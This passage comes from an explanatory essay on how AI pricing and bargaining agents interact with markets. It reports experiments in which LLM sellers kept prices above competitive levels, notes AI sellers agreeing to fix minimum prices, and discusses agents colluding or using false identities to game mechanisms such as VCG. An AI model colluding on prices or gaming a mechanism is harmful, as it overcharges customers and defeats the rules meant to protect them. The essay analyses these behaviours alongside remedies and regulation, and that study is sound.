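Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, and the first column supports that conclusion. The second column is less reassuring because, with GPT-5-mini, even the unequal pairs charged $2.00 or more, above the monopoly price. The patient pair charged $2.31. According to the market's demand formula, nearly two thirds of customers would buy nothing at that price, compared with 6% at the competitive price, and the sellers would earn only about 7% more than if they competed.

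Adding sellers also helps less than the published percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last column instead uses the competitive price for each group's size, calculated from the same demand formula.

| DeepSeek sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for this group | Above that price |
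|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a group of three, $2.00, although they might have chosen it because it is a round number. The five sellers' prices never settled, and their figure is the lowest price in the final round. Even so, customers paid noticeably more than in a competitive market of that size.

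Lee mixed models from four companies, using the cheapest version of each. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with four sellers competing for 200 rounds in each run. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. In the table, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

| Four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
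| All Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

Markets with one seller of each kind were nearly competitive, but mixed markets as a whole did not differ significantly from uniform ones. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and settled at a high price, and it tended to raise its partners' prices. When paired with Claude or DeepSeek, it earned less than its partner, because the partner charged slightly less and took some of its customers. An authority that targeted the seller leading prices up would therefore often target one that gained little.

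The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, not because they competed. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of $3.00, which they described in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. They earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition.

### Collusion or failure to compete?

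Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Calvano's sellers fit this definition best, since they retaliated when a rival was forced to cut its price. The language models in Lee's markets look more inattentive than collusive. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. Other sellers could have undercut them with little risk, and DeepSeek did. The GPT-4 agents fall somewhere in between, because they showed concern about price wars more often than they engaged in them.

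The reason sellers keep prices high affects what will happen as the software improves, although a customer pays $1.90 instead of the competitive price of $1.47 whatever the reason. Sellers that overlook a profitable price cut should start to find it, and prices should fall, but sellers that hold back because they expect retaliation may become better at colluding. The evidence so far is mixed, because GPT-5-mini charged more than the smaller DeepSeek model but also exceeded the monopoly price, which a skilled cartel would not do.

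The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted the software. The increase began about a year later, which suggests that the programs took time to learn. Without access to the software, the researchers could not check whether the programs punished rivals' price cuts or had simply stopped cutting prices.

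Theory gives some reason to expect that one seller can break up collusion among pricing programs by pricing differently. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, model N sellers whose programs are in equilibrium at any price up to the monopoly price. If one seller with no more than the median profit switches to no-regret play, the average price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N of the monopoly price. This limit is 85% with two sellers, 52% with five and 33% with ten. It falls much faster if several sellers switch.

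That protection may not last. The limit on the effect of one seller switching programs assumes that the other sellers' programs were not designed with such a switch in mind. If they can adapt to whichever seller has switched, prices can stay high in a market of any size. Sellers also have a reason to adopt language models. In Bichler and colleagues' market, a language model took 71% to 72% of the combined profit against each of four standard learning programs over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. Customers benefit while only one seller uses a language model, but if a second seller adopts one too, the two models may keep prices high.

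High prices seem most likely where a few sellers all use pricing agents and can see each other's prices. Petrol stations and airline routes often fit that description, while markets with many different sellers fit it less well. Nobody has yet measured how language models affect prices in real markets.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. Garra found that a warning lowered DeepSeek's prices but left some above the competitive level. In *Institutional AI* (2026), where the agents chose quantities instead of prices, Lee reports that a written ban did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. This remedy also depends on sellers including the instruction, even though they profit from leaving it out.

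Penalties change that incentive, but their form matters. In Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of cartels, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price that a lasting cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same at every price. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price. If a cartel faces a 20% chance of paying triple damages, each extra dollar of overcharge costs it 60 cents on average. When Garra subtracted expected damages from the agents' profits, prices under the more collusive prompt fell close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer significant. Researchers can calculate the competitive price exactly in a simulation, but a court would have to estimate it.

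Garra got the largest effect by adding a third seller that set random prices. Such a seller would probably need a subsidy in a real market. A marketplace could do something similar more cheaply by showing customers the lower-priced sellers first. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found that this can destabilise collusion among Q-learning sellers.

Restricting what agents know about their rivals has less certain effects. It lowered prices in the experiments above, but customers also need to see prices, and agents can learn about rivals from their own sales. In one pair of runs by Bichler and colleagues, hiding the rival's prices from one of two differently configured agents lowered the average market price from 36 to 26 cents, whereas competition would have brought it to 13 cents or less.

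Regulators could also test the software. Hartline, Long and Zhang have proposed auditing sellers for regret, using their past prices and earnings. A check for swap regret takes rivals' past prices as given and tests whether undercutting them would have been more profitable. It would therefore catch sellers that keep prices high for fear of retaliation. It would also catch slow learners, and it needs no proof of intent. But it would in effect oblige sellers to take profitable opportunities to undercut rivals, which goes well beyond what competition law now requires. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, not just the model, in several kinds of market, because the model's prices depend on its inputs, how often it acts and which sellers it competes with. They also recommend keeping records of the system's inputs, prices and human overrides.

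### RealPage and the limits of the law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but sellers may legally watch each other and independently charge the same high price. The best-known case about pricing software, against RealPage, therefore concerned the information landlords shared.

In 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company private data about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' private data when it recommends a rent, and to train its models on that data only if it is at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing users. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal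 data as support for this approach, although the result for GPT-5-mini suggests that restricting data may not be enough.

Using the same software is not in itself illegal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests in Las Vegas who complained that competing hotels had licensed the same pricing program. The guests had not alleged that the program shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

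Some states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, bans pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices, and makes such lawsuits easier to start. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords. At the federal level, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that they need to understand their own pricing technology and that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

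EU law prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices", a broader category in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for the prices its algorithm sets, and exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm can be illegal. But EU courts have long allowed companies to adapt to their competitors' observed behavior. If two shops each buy their own pricing agent, share no private data and their prices gradually rise to the monopoly level, they probably break neither US nor EU competition law.

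## Can rules make self-interest serve collective welfare?

Competition law tries to stop harmful coordination by forbidding certain agreements. Rules can also change what each action costs an agent, or how the agents' messages determine the outcome. Economists call such a set of rules a *mechanism*. Its designer leaves the agents' goals unchanged and looks for rules under which each agent's best choice is also good for the group.

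### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. In his two-road network, when a fraction x of drivers are on the narrow road, one more driver delays them by x hours in total. Suppose the government charges a toll there worth x hours of a driver's time. Time and toll on the narrow road then add up to 2x hours, while the wide road still takes 1 hour. Drivers split evenly, since 2x = 1 at x = 1/2, and the average trip takes 3/4 of an hour, the shortest possible average.

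*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* notes that such tolls also make the equilibrium match the best routing in other networks. They work for the four jobs choosing between two servers too. A third job joining server A should pay a toll of 2, the total delay it adds to the other two. Server A would then cost it 3 + 2 = 5, compared with 4 on server B, so it stays on B. The total delay is then 12, the minimum.

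The toll alone doesn't make drivers better off. A driver on the narrow road saves half an hour but pays a toll worth half an hour, so everyone still bears a cost equal to one hour. The government collects the whole gain as revenue, worth an average of a quarter of an hour per driver. If it divides this money equally among all drivers, each driver's cost falls to three quarters of an hour.

To set the toll, the government must know how traffic affects delays and how much drivers value their time. Small errors do little harm in this example. Even a toll worth a quarter of an hour, half the correct amount, achieves three quarters of the possible saving. But a toll worth a full hour empties the narrow road, and the average trip takes an hour again. In many networks the right toll also depends on how many drivers will turn up. *Improving the Price of Anarchy* studies rules that work without this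 information, such as limiting how many drivers may enter a road. Admitting only half of Pigou's drivers to the narrow road achieves the optimum without a toll. For any two parallel roads with linear delays, the best rule of this kind keeps total delay within about 1.19 times the minimum, compared with 4/3 without it.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, has introduced a feature that lets website owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues see this as an application of Pigou's logic. But the owner sets the fee, and the most profitable fee may be much higher than the cost of a visit.

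### Bargaining instead of tolls

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when one person's activity harms another, the two can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. Suppose a workshop earns $50 a day from a noisy machine that does $80 worth of harm to a neighbour. If the workshop has the right to make noise, the neighbour can pay it $65 a day to stop, and both gain $15. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, she would want at least $80 a day to accept the noise, which is more than the machine earns. The machine stops in both cases without a government having to measure the harm, and the initial right determines only whether the neighbour has to pay.

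For private bargaining to serve collective welfare, rights must be clear, deals enforceable and bargaining costs negligible. Suppose a workshop has the right to make noise, and it and a neighbor could gain $30 together if it stopped its machine. If negotiating costs more than $30, the machine keeps running. Such costs usually rule out bargaining among thousands of people, which is a common reason for regulating pollution instead.

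Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes that AI agents could remove most of these costs. In one example, an agent for a family whose child has asthma quotes a high price for diesel trucks to enter the family's street. A delivery company's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and either pays or goes around. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting a factory's emissions. Shahidi and colleagues make a similar argument about markets. Negotiating takes an agent only computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them months ahead. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

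Krier still wants courts to enforce the deals and the state to ban actions that could cause a catastrophe. He also accepts that the starting rights affect the outcome when some people are much poorer than others. A poor farmer, for example, may accept a low price from a polluter because he needs cash. Shahidi and colleagues point out that easy negotiation creates its own externalities. If agents can apply for jobs with almost no effort, employers have to sort through far more applications, and good candidates become harder to find. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

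### What cheap bargaining cannot fix

Bargaining can fail even when it costs nothing, because each side knows something the other doesn't. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a seller and a buyer who each know their own value for an item but not the other's. The values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range. If the ranges overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can ensure that the seller and buyer trade whenever the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider subsidises them.

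The theorem covers every procedure, even one in which AI agents exchange a million offers a second. Software could replace any procedure by asking both sides for their values and then bargaining exactly as they would have. If one side could gain by lying to the software, it could also have gained by bargaining differently itself, so it wasn't playing its best strategy. It is therefore enough to study mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium, a result economists call the *revelation principle*.

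Getting a buyer and a seller to report their values honestly can require a subsidy as large as the gain from trade. Suppose an item is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. The buyer has no reason to understate his value if he pays the lowest value he could report and still get the item, which is 0.4. The seller has no reason to overstate hers if she receives the highest value she could report and still sell, which is 0.6. Somebody else must supply the 0.2 difference, which is the entire gain from the trade. Other schemes that induce honesty and efficient trade need at least as large a subsidy on average. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the subsidy averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade.

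Without a subsidy, the best workable rule in this case lets the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trading at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for (2/3)s + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers (2/3)b + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though both could have gained.

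*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) puts the average gain under this rule at 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The rule misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain. A fixed price of 1/2, which each side can only accept or refuse, still achieves 75% of the possible gain, and neither side has to guess what the other will do.

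Private information also changes Coase's conclusion about rights, since the initial right can affect whether the machine runs as well as who pays. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extend the theorem and find that under certain assumptions, including uniformly distributed values, the most efficient mechanism favours the status quo. There will be too much noise if the workshop starts with the right to make it, and too little if the neighbour starts with the right to quiet.

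AI bargaining may still be useful despite the theorem. If high costs now prevent a deal altogether, achieving 84% of the possible gain would be a large improvement. Kang and Vondrák also note that the losses disappear in markets with many buyers and sellers of the same good. Two traders who deal with each other often could also commit to a mechanism in advance, before they know how much each trade will be worth to them. Efficient trade is then possible without a subsidy, as long as neither can withdraw when it expects to lose.

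Deals that need everyone's consent are much harder to complete. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of completing a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the number of people who must agree grows. Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with residents who hold out for more money. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the club makes the developer a single offer. He argues that owners gain nothing by exaggerating because everyone receives the same price. But if every owner must accept, that price has to be at least the highest amount anyone enters. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30. The price is 30 each, and the third owner can raise her payment to 35 by entering 35, provided the developer is willing to pay 105 in total. Krier also suggests taxing people on the amounts they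 claim, which would make exaggeration costly.

### Paying for the difference you make

A different mechanism gives agents a reason to be honest about a shared decision, if they can't opt out. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, between 1961 and 1973. Everyone reports what each possible decision is worth to them. The organiser chooses the decision with the highest total reported value and charges each person the amount by which their participation makes the others worse off.

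Suppose a town offers to put up a streetlight outside three houses. It is worth +6 to Clara and +3 to David, but −7 to Elena, because it would shine into her bedroom. The total is +2, so the town builds it.

| | Own value | Others' total without this person | Others' total with this person | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | +6 | 0 (no light) | −4 | 4 |
| David | +3 | 0 (no light) | −1 | 1 |
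| Elena | −7 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Without Clara, the total would be 3 − 7 = −4, so there would be no light and the other two would get 0. Her participation costs them 4, so she pays 4. Reporting more than 6 would change nothing for her. Reporting less than 4 would prevent the light and lose her a net gain of 2. Elena could stop the light by claiming a harm of more than 9, but she would then pay the 9 that Clara and David lose, to avoid a harm of only 7.

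In general, if the organiser chooses x* and vⱼ(x) is the value that person j reports for decision x, person i pays

maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

Subtracting this from i's own value leaves the total value of x* to the group, minus a term that i's report can't affect. So i wants the organiser to choose the decision with the highest total, and does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. With a single item for sale, the rule becomes Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

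### Where the money goes

The streetlight creates a net gain of 2, but the town collects a combined 5 from Clara and David. If that money leaves the group, Clara and David end up with 2 each and Elena with −7. The total is −3, so the three would have been better off as a group without the light.

Giving the money back can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the town gives Clara's and David's payments to Elena as compensation. If she claims a harm of 8.9 instead of 7, the town still builds the light, but Clara's payment rises to 5.9 and David's to 2.9, so Elena receives 8.8 instead of 5.

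If Elena has a right to darkness and must agree to the light, the town runs a deficit instead. To keep her honest, it has to pay her the full 9 that the light is worth to the others. It still collects only 5, so it is short by 4. In 1961, Vickrey found that a government agency running such a scheme for buyers and sellers would likewise have to pay suppliers more than it collected from purchasers.

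Other payment rules offer little help. Ausubel and Milgrom explain in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism that always makes honest bidding the best strategy, chooses the most valuable outcome and neither charges nor pays losing bidders. But the surplus shrinks as the group grows, because one person rarely changes the decision in a large group, so few people have to pay. Hellwig (2021) shows that, in a model of public goods, the surplus becomes negligible when there are many participants.

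### Collusion and false names

VCG protects against a single liar but not against two who cooperate. If Clara and David each claim that the streetlight is worth 20, neither is decisive, because the other's claim alone outweighs Elena's loss of 7, so neither pays anything. The same false claims would get the light installed for free even if it did Elena 12 worth of harm and should not be installed.

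Clara doesn't need David's help if she can take part under two names and claim 20 under each. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002), Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara study this problem in auctions where people can bid on packages of items. In one example, a bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival will pay 12 for the pair but nothing for a single item. The first bidder wins both items either way, but pays 12 under one name and only 10 under two, because each name wins one item and pays 12 − 7 = 5. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can always allocate the items efficiently while leaving bidders no reason to use false names.

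The proof depends on bidders who need a whole package. Ausubel and Milgrom show that these weaknesses disappear if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, so that a higher price for one item never reduces a bidder's demand for another. An auction of computing time could meet this condition if each extra hour were worth less to every bidder than the one before. It would not meet the condition if some bidders needed eight processors at once and had no use for seven.

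### Voting without payments

For matters such as a neighbourhood's character, Krier would give everyone an equal vote instead of letting people pay for what they want. This prevents richer people from outbidding poorer ones, but it also removes the payments that make honesty worthwhile under VCG.

Suppose nine residents must choose between a park, a library and a car park, and the option with the most votes wins.

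| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Library | Car park |
| 3 | Library | Park | Car park |
| 2 | Car park | Library | Park |

If everyone votes honestly, the park wins with four votes. But the two residents who want the car park can do better by voting for the library, which then wins with five.

Suppose a voting rule always picks one winner, at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that under any such rule, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

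*Introduction to mechanism design* lists limiting the preferences that voters can have among the usual ways around the theorem. Suppose three people prefer room temperatures of 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each is less comfortable the further the temperature is from their favourite. If the rule is to choose the middle request, the room is set to 20 degrees. The person who wants 25 gains nothing by asking for 30, and asking for less than 20 would only make the room colder. A simple majority vote between two options also gives voters no reason to lie.

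### Sharing what a team produces

In these cases, people hide what they want. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that hidden effort causes a similar problem. His teams differ from Marschak and Radner's because the members share the output but each bears the burden of their own effort. If nobody can observe individual effort and output varies smoothly with effort, no way of dividing the whole output among the members makes the efficient effort levels an equilibrium.

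Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to a team's output, and e units cost the member who makes them e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then e, so more effort benefits the team as a whole until e reaches 1. In a team of two with equal shares, each member gets back only half of what she adds, so she stops at 1/2. The team's output minus effort costs is then 3/4, when it could have been 1. For a team of ten, it is 0.95 out of a possible 5.

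Members would work hard enough if each received the full value of what she added, but the output isn't large enough to pay all of them that much. The same problem arises for VCG when everyone must consent, and for the buyer and seller. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider. The team of two could agree to keep its output only if it reaches 2, and otherwise give it all to the outsider. If both members make an effort of 1, each gets 1 at a cost of 1/2, and neither gains by slacking. But both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since one member working alone would bear a cost of 2 to receive 1. The outsider also profits when the team fails, so he might pay a member to slack off.

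### What changes when the agents are software

AI agents could make several of these mechanisms more practical by doing the calculations. In a package auction with 20 items, a bidder may have to value more than a million combinations. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to work out such preferences from ordinary language and people's past choices. The same ability could extend the *deferred acceptance* algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, to larger job markets. The algorithm matches workers to employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. If workers make the proposals, they have no reason to lie about their preferences, but they must be able to rank all their options.

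But complexity is only part of the reason that VCG is rare. Ausubel and Milgrom note that organisers have successfully used other kinds of package auction, for example to buy school milk in Chile and bus services in London. They put more weight on VCG's low revenue and its vulnerability to collusion and bidding under false names. In one of their examples, two bidders are each willing to pay $2 billion for one of two licences, and a third is willing to pay $2 billion for the pair. Under VCG, the first two win and pay nothing. Faster computers don't solve that problem, and they may help agents find profitable lies. Some voting rules are hard to manipulate partly because working out how to vote dishonestly takes a lot of calculation.

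The assumption that each participant has one identity is harder to maintain with software agents, because operators can easily copy or rename them. Shahidi and colleagues discuss tying agents to verified people, for example through iris scans, which would stop one person from voting twice. But if agents also had to reveal whom they represent, a buyer couldn't use them to do what Disney did when it bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices.

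Agents may also be less independent than the theory assumes. If Clara and David use the same model, their agents might both decide to exaggerate without exchanging a message. Agents that can talk privately may agree to exaggerate, much as Anthropic's AI sellers agreed to fix minimum prices.

In bilateral trade, a seller who can run the same model as the buyer's agent could observe how the model bargains at different spending limits, then infer the buyer's private limit from the agent's offers. The two would then complete more of the worthwhile trades, but the seller could take nearly all the gain.

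## What goal should each agent be given?

A mechanism has to work with whatever its participants want, but someone who builds software agents can also write their goals. In *Game Theory and Distributed Control*, Marden and Shamma (2015) describe this as a newer use of game theory. Economists traditionally used game theory to describe and influence societies, and engineers now use it to decide how the parts of a system should behave. An engineer doing this needs a measure of collective welfare and a way to turn it into a goal for each agent.

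### Adding up what people want

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, if three conditions hold. First, each person has consistent preferences over gambles, so that a gamble is worth the average utility of its possible results. Second, society's preferences are consistent in the same way. Third, society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is.

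Because of the indifference condition, the social value of a prospect can depend only on each person's utility. A coin flip between two prospects gives each person the average of her two utilities, and its social value is the average of the two social values. The same is true for any other odds, with the averages weighted by those odds. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves these averages, so social value must be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

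The theorem does not determine the weights, and it guarantees positive weights only if society also favours every Pareto improvement. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a sum ignores whether the procedure is fair. If two patients would benefit equally from the same kidney, giving it to either one produces the same total as tossing a coin. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is better must reject at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions about social preferences.

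Harsanyi's sum also requires information about how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that use only rankings, turning any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking. He required that society prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that the social ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. In 1951 he proved that the only rule that meets these requirements is a dictatorship, in which society always adopts one particular person's preferences.

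Majority voting fails because it may not produce a ranking. Suppose three people share an AI assistant. Ana ranks speed first, then cost, then privacy. Ben's order is cost, privacy, speed, and Cara's is privacy, speed, cost. Speed beats cost, cost beats privacy, and privacy beats speed, each by two votes to one.

Giving two points for each first place and one for each second place avoids such cycles, but it lets a third option affect the comparison. Cost wins by 7 points to 6 if three people rank speed first, cost second and privacy third, and two others rank cost first, privacy second and speed third. If those two then move privacy to the bottom, speed wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their preference between speed and cost. A designer can avoid Arrow's result by measuring how strongly people feel, but must then decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

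Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply Harsanyi's sum to AI systems whose decisions affect many people. Developers usually train a model on everyone's pooled ratings of its answers, which avoids deciding how to weigh people who disagree. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose that the designer choose directly among the welfare consequences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of a decision. A model's *impact* is its average effect on those features, so it determines everyone's welfare. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so finding the best one is a standard optimisation problem.

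Suppose a system makes two kinds of decision equally often, each between options A and B.

| Effect of choosing A instead of B | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of decision | +6 | −4 |
| Second kind of decision | −1 | +2 |

Always choosing A gives the highest total. Compared with choosing at random, Ana gains 1.25 per decision on average and Ben loses 0.5, for a total gain of 0.75. If the designer insists that nobody do worse than under random choice, the system should choose A in only 75% of decisions of the first kind. Ana then gains 0.5 and Ben breaks even, so protecting Ben reduces the total gain by a third.

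People could also influence a sum by exaggerating their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following the preferences of one randomly chosen person removes the incentive to exaggerate. But Ana and Ben disagree about both kinds of decision, so in this example neither would gain anything on average. The designer still has to choose the weights and decide how much harm to allow.

### The total, or the difference each agent makes

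Once the designer has a welfare measure W, the obvious goal to give every agent is W. This removes any conflict between the agents' goals, but they can still settle on the worse of two equilibria, like the team that kept its old file format.

W can also be hard to learn from. Suppose a hundred agents act at once, and one of them could raise W by 1 by choosing better. If the contributions of the other 99 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, W varies by about 10 for reasons unrelated to that agent. The agent would need to try each action about 800 times for the difference to exceed twice its standard error. Researchers call this the problem of *credit assignment*. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* adds that giving every agent the total requires centralised communication.

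An alternative is to give each agent its *marginal contribution*:

uᵢ = W(all) − W(without i)

W(without i) doesn't depend on what agent i does. So when only i changes its action, the value of its goal changes by exactly as much as W does, which makes W an exact potential of the game. Agents that take turns improving their own results can only raise W, and the outcome with the highest W is always an equilibrium.

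In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) call this goal the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. W(without i) removes the agent's actions and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the designer doesn't have to work out how the others would have behaved. Subtracting it also removes much of the noise from other agents. If the hundred agents' contributions simply add up, each agent's goal depends only on its own contribution.

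Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated computer networks in which an agent at each router decided where to send data. When every agent used shortest-path routing, which sends data along the lowest-cost path for that data, costs were up to 32% higher than when agents learned from an approximate version of their marginal contribution. The learning agents also almost always avoided Braess's paradox. They used rough estimates of costs, while the shortest-path agents had exact figures for the current load.

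Marginal contributions are harder to use as wages when agents depend heavily on one another. When three agents write parts of a program worth 90 that fails if any part is missing, each has a marginal contribution of 90. Paying each agent that amount would cost 270, which is more than the program is worth. The numbers cause no difficulty when they are used only as goals in software.

### Improving the worst equilibrium or the best

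Giving each agent its marginal contribution as its goal makes the best outcome stable, but worse outcomes can be stable too. Suppose two drones watch for wildfires, and W is the total value of the sites they cover. Drone 1 can watch the north site, worth 10, or the east site, worth 9. Drone 2 can watch the north site or the south site, worth 1. If drone 1 watches the north and drone 2 the south, W is 11. Drone 1 would lower its contribution from 10 to 9 by moving east, and drone 2 would lower its contribution from 1 to 0 by moving north. So both stay, although covering the east and north would raise W to 19. Giving both drones W as their goal wouldn't help, since either move alone would lower W to 10.

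A different rule solves this by giving two drones at the same site half its value each. Drone 2 then gets 5 by joining drone 1 in the north, and drone 1 responds by moving east, where it gets 9. But the rule fails if drone 1 can watch only the north site and the south site is worth 4. Drone 2 gets more from half the north site than from the south site, so nobody watches the south.

| | Highest possible W | W at equilibrium with marginal contributions | W at equilibrium with half shares |
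|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 19 | 11 or 19 | 19 |
| Second case | 14 | 14 | 10 |

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, prove that this trade-off between the best and worst equilibria is unavoidable if an agent's goal depends only on the value of its site and the number of agents there. If each agent maximizes its marginal contribution, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium may achieve only half as much. The rule with the best guarantee for large groups ensures about 63% of the best outcome's value at every equilibrium, but in some cases even the best equilibrium achieves no more than that.

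More information can remove the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare its own best free site with the best free site that some chain of moves could fill. The agent uses the sharing rule if the second site is worth more, and its marginal contribution otherwise. In the first case, drone 2 learns that drone 1 could move to a free site worth 9, so it joins drone 1 in the north. In the second case, no such site exists, so drone 2 stays in the south. With this information, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, and the guarantee for the worst equilibrium stays at about 63%.

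The same tension limits tolls. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, prove that if tolls depend only on a road's own delays, the best outcome is always an equilibrium only when agents are charged for the delay they add to others. But *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) finds that when each agent is a noticeable part of the traffic, this toll can make the worst equilibrium worse than it would be with no toll. For linear delays, the local tolls that most improve the worst equilibrium lower the limit on its total delay from 2.5 to about 2.012 times the minimum. In some networks with those tolls, even the best equilibrium has a total delay close to that limit.

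Which equilibrium the designer should worry about depends on how the agents learn. Given enough time, agents that use log-linear learning with marginal contributions spend most of it at the highest W, while simpler learners may stop at the first equilibrium they reach. Some of the worst equilibria are also easy to escape. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) notes that in resource-allocation games that reach the worst-case limit, agents are indifferent between their equilibrium actions and the optimal ones. The drones approach that limit as the east site's value rises to 10 and the south site's falls to 0, at which point drone 1 loses nothing by moving east.

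### Giving the group some weight

An LLM agent usually has its own task, so its designer may not want to replace its goal entirely. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, propose mixing the agent's own payoff Rᵢ with the group's average payoff:

(1 − λ)Rᵢ + λW/n

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it cares only about the average. Mumcu and Yilmaz apply this to n agents that share a resource with capacity C, such as a limit on how often they may call an online service. Agent i requests xᵢ units and the total request is X. Its payoff is

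Rᵢ = xᵢ − (β/n) · max(0, X − C)

Above capacity, each extra unit therefore costs the group β, split equally. If β is between 1 and n, a selfish agent gains by asking for more even though the group loses. With a weight of λ, one more unit changes the agent's goal by

(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n = [n − β − λ(n − 1)]/n

This is zero or negative when λ ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1), and the agent then has no reason to add to an overload. With five agents and β = 1.6, a selfish agent gains 0.68 from an extra unit, while the group as a whole loses 0.6. The threshold for λ is then 3.4/4 = 0.85. If β is 3, the threshold falls to 0.5.

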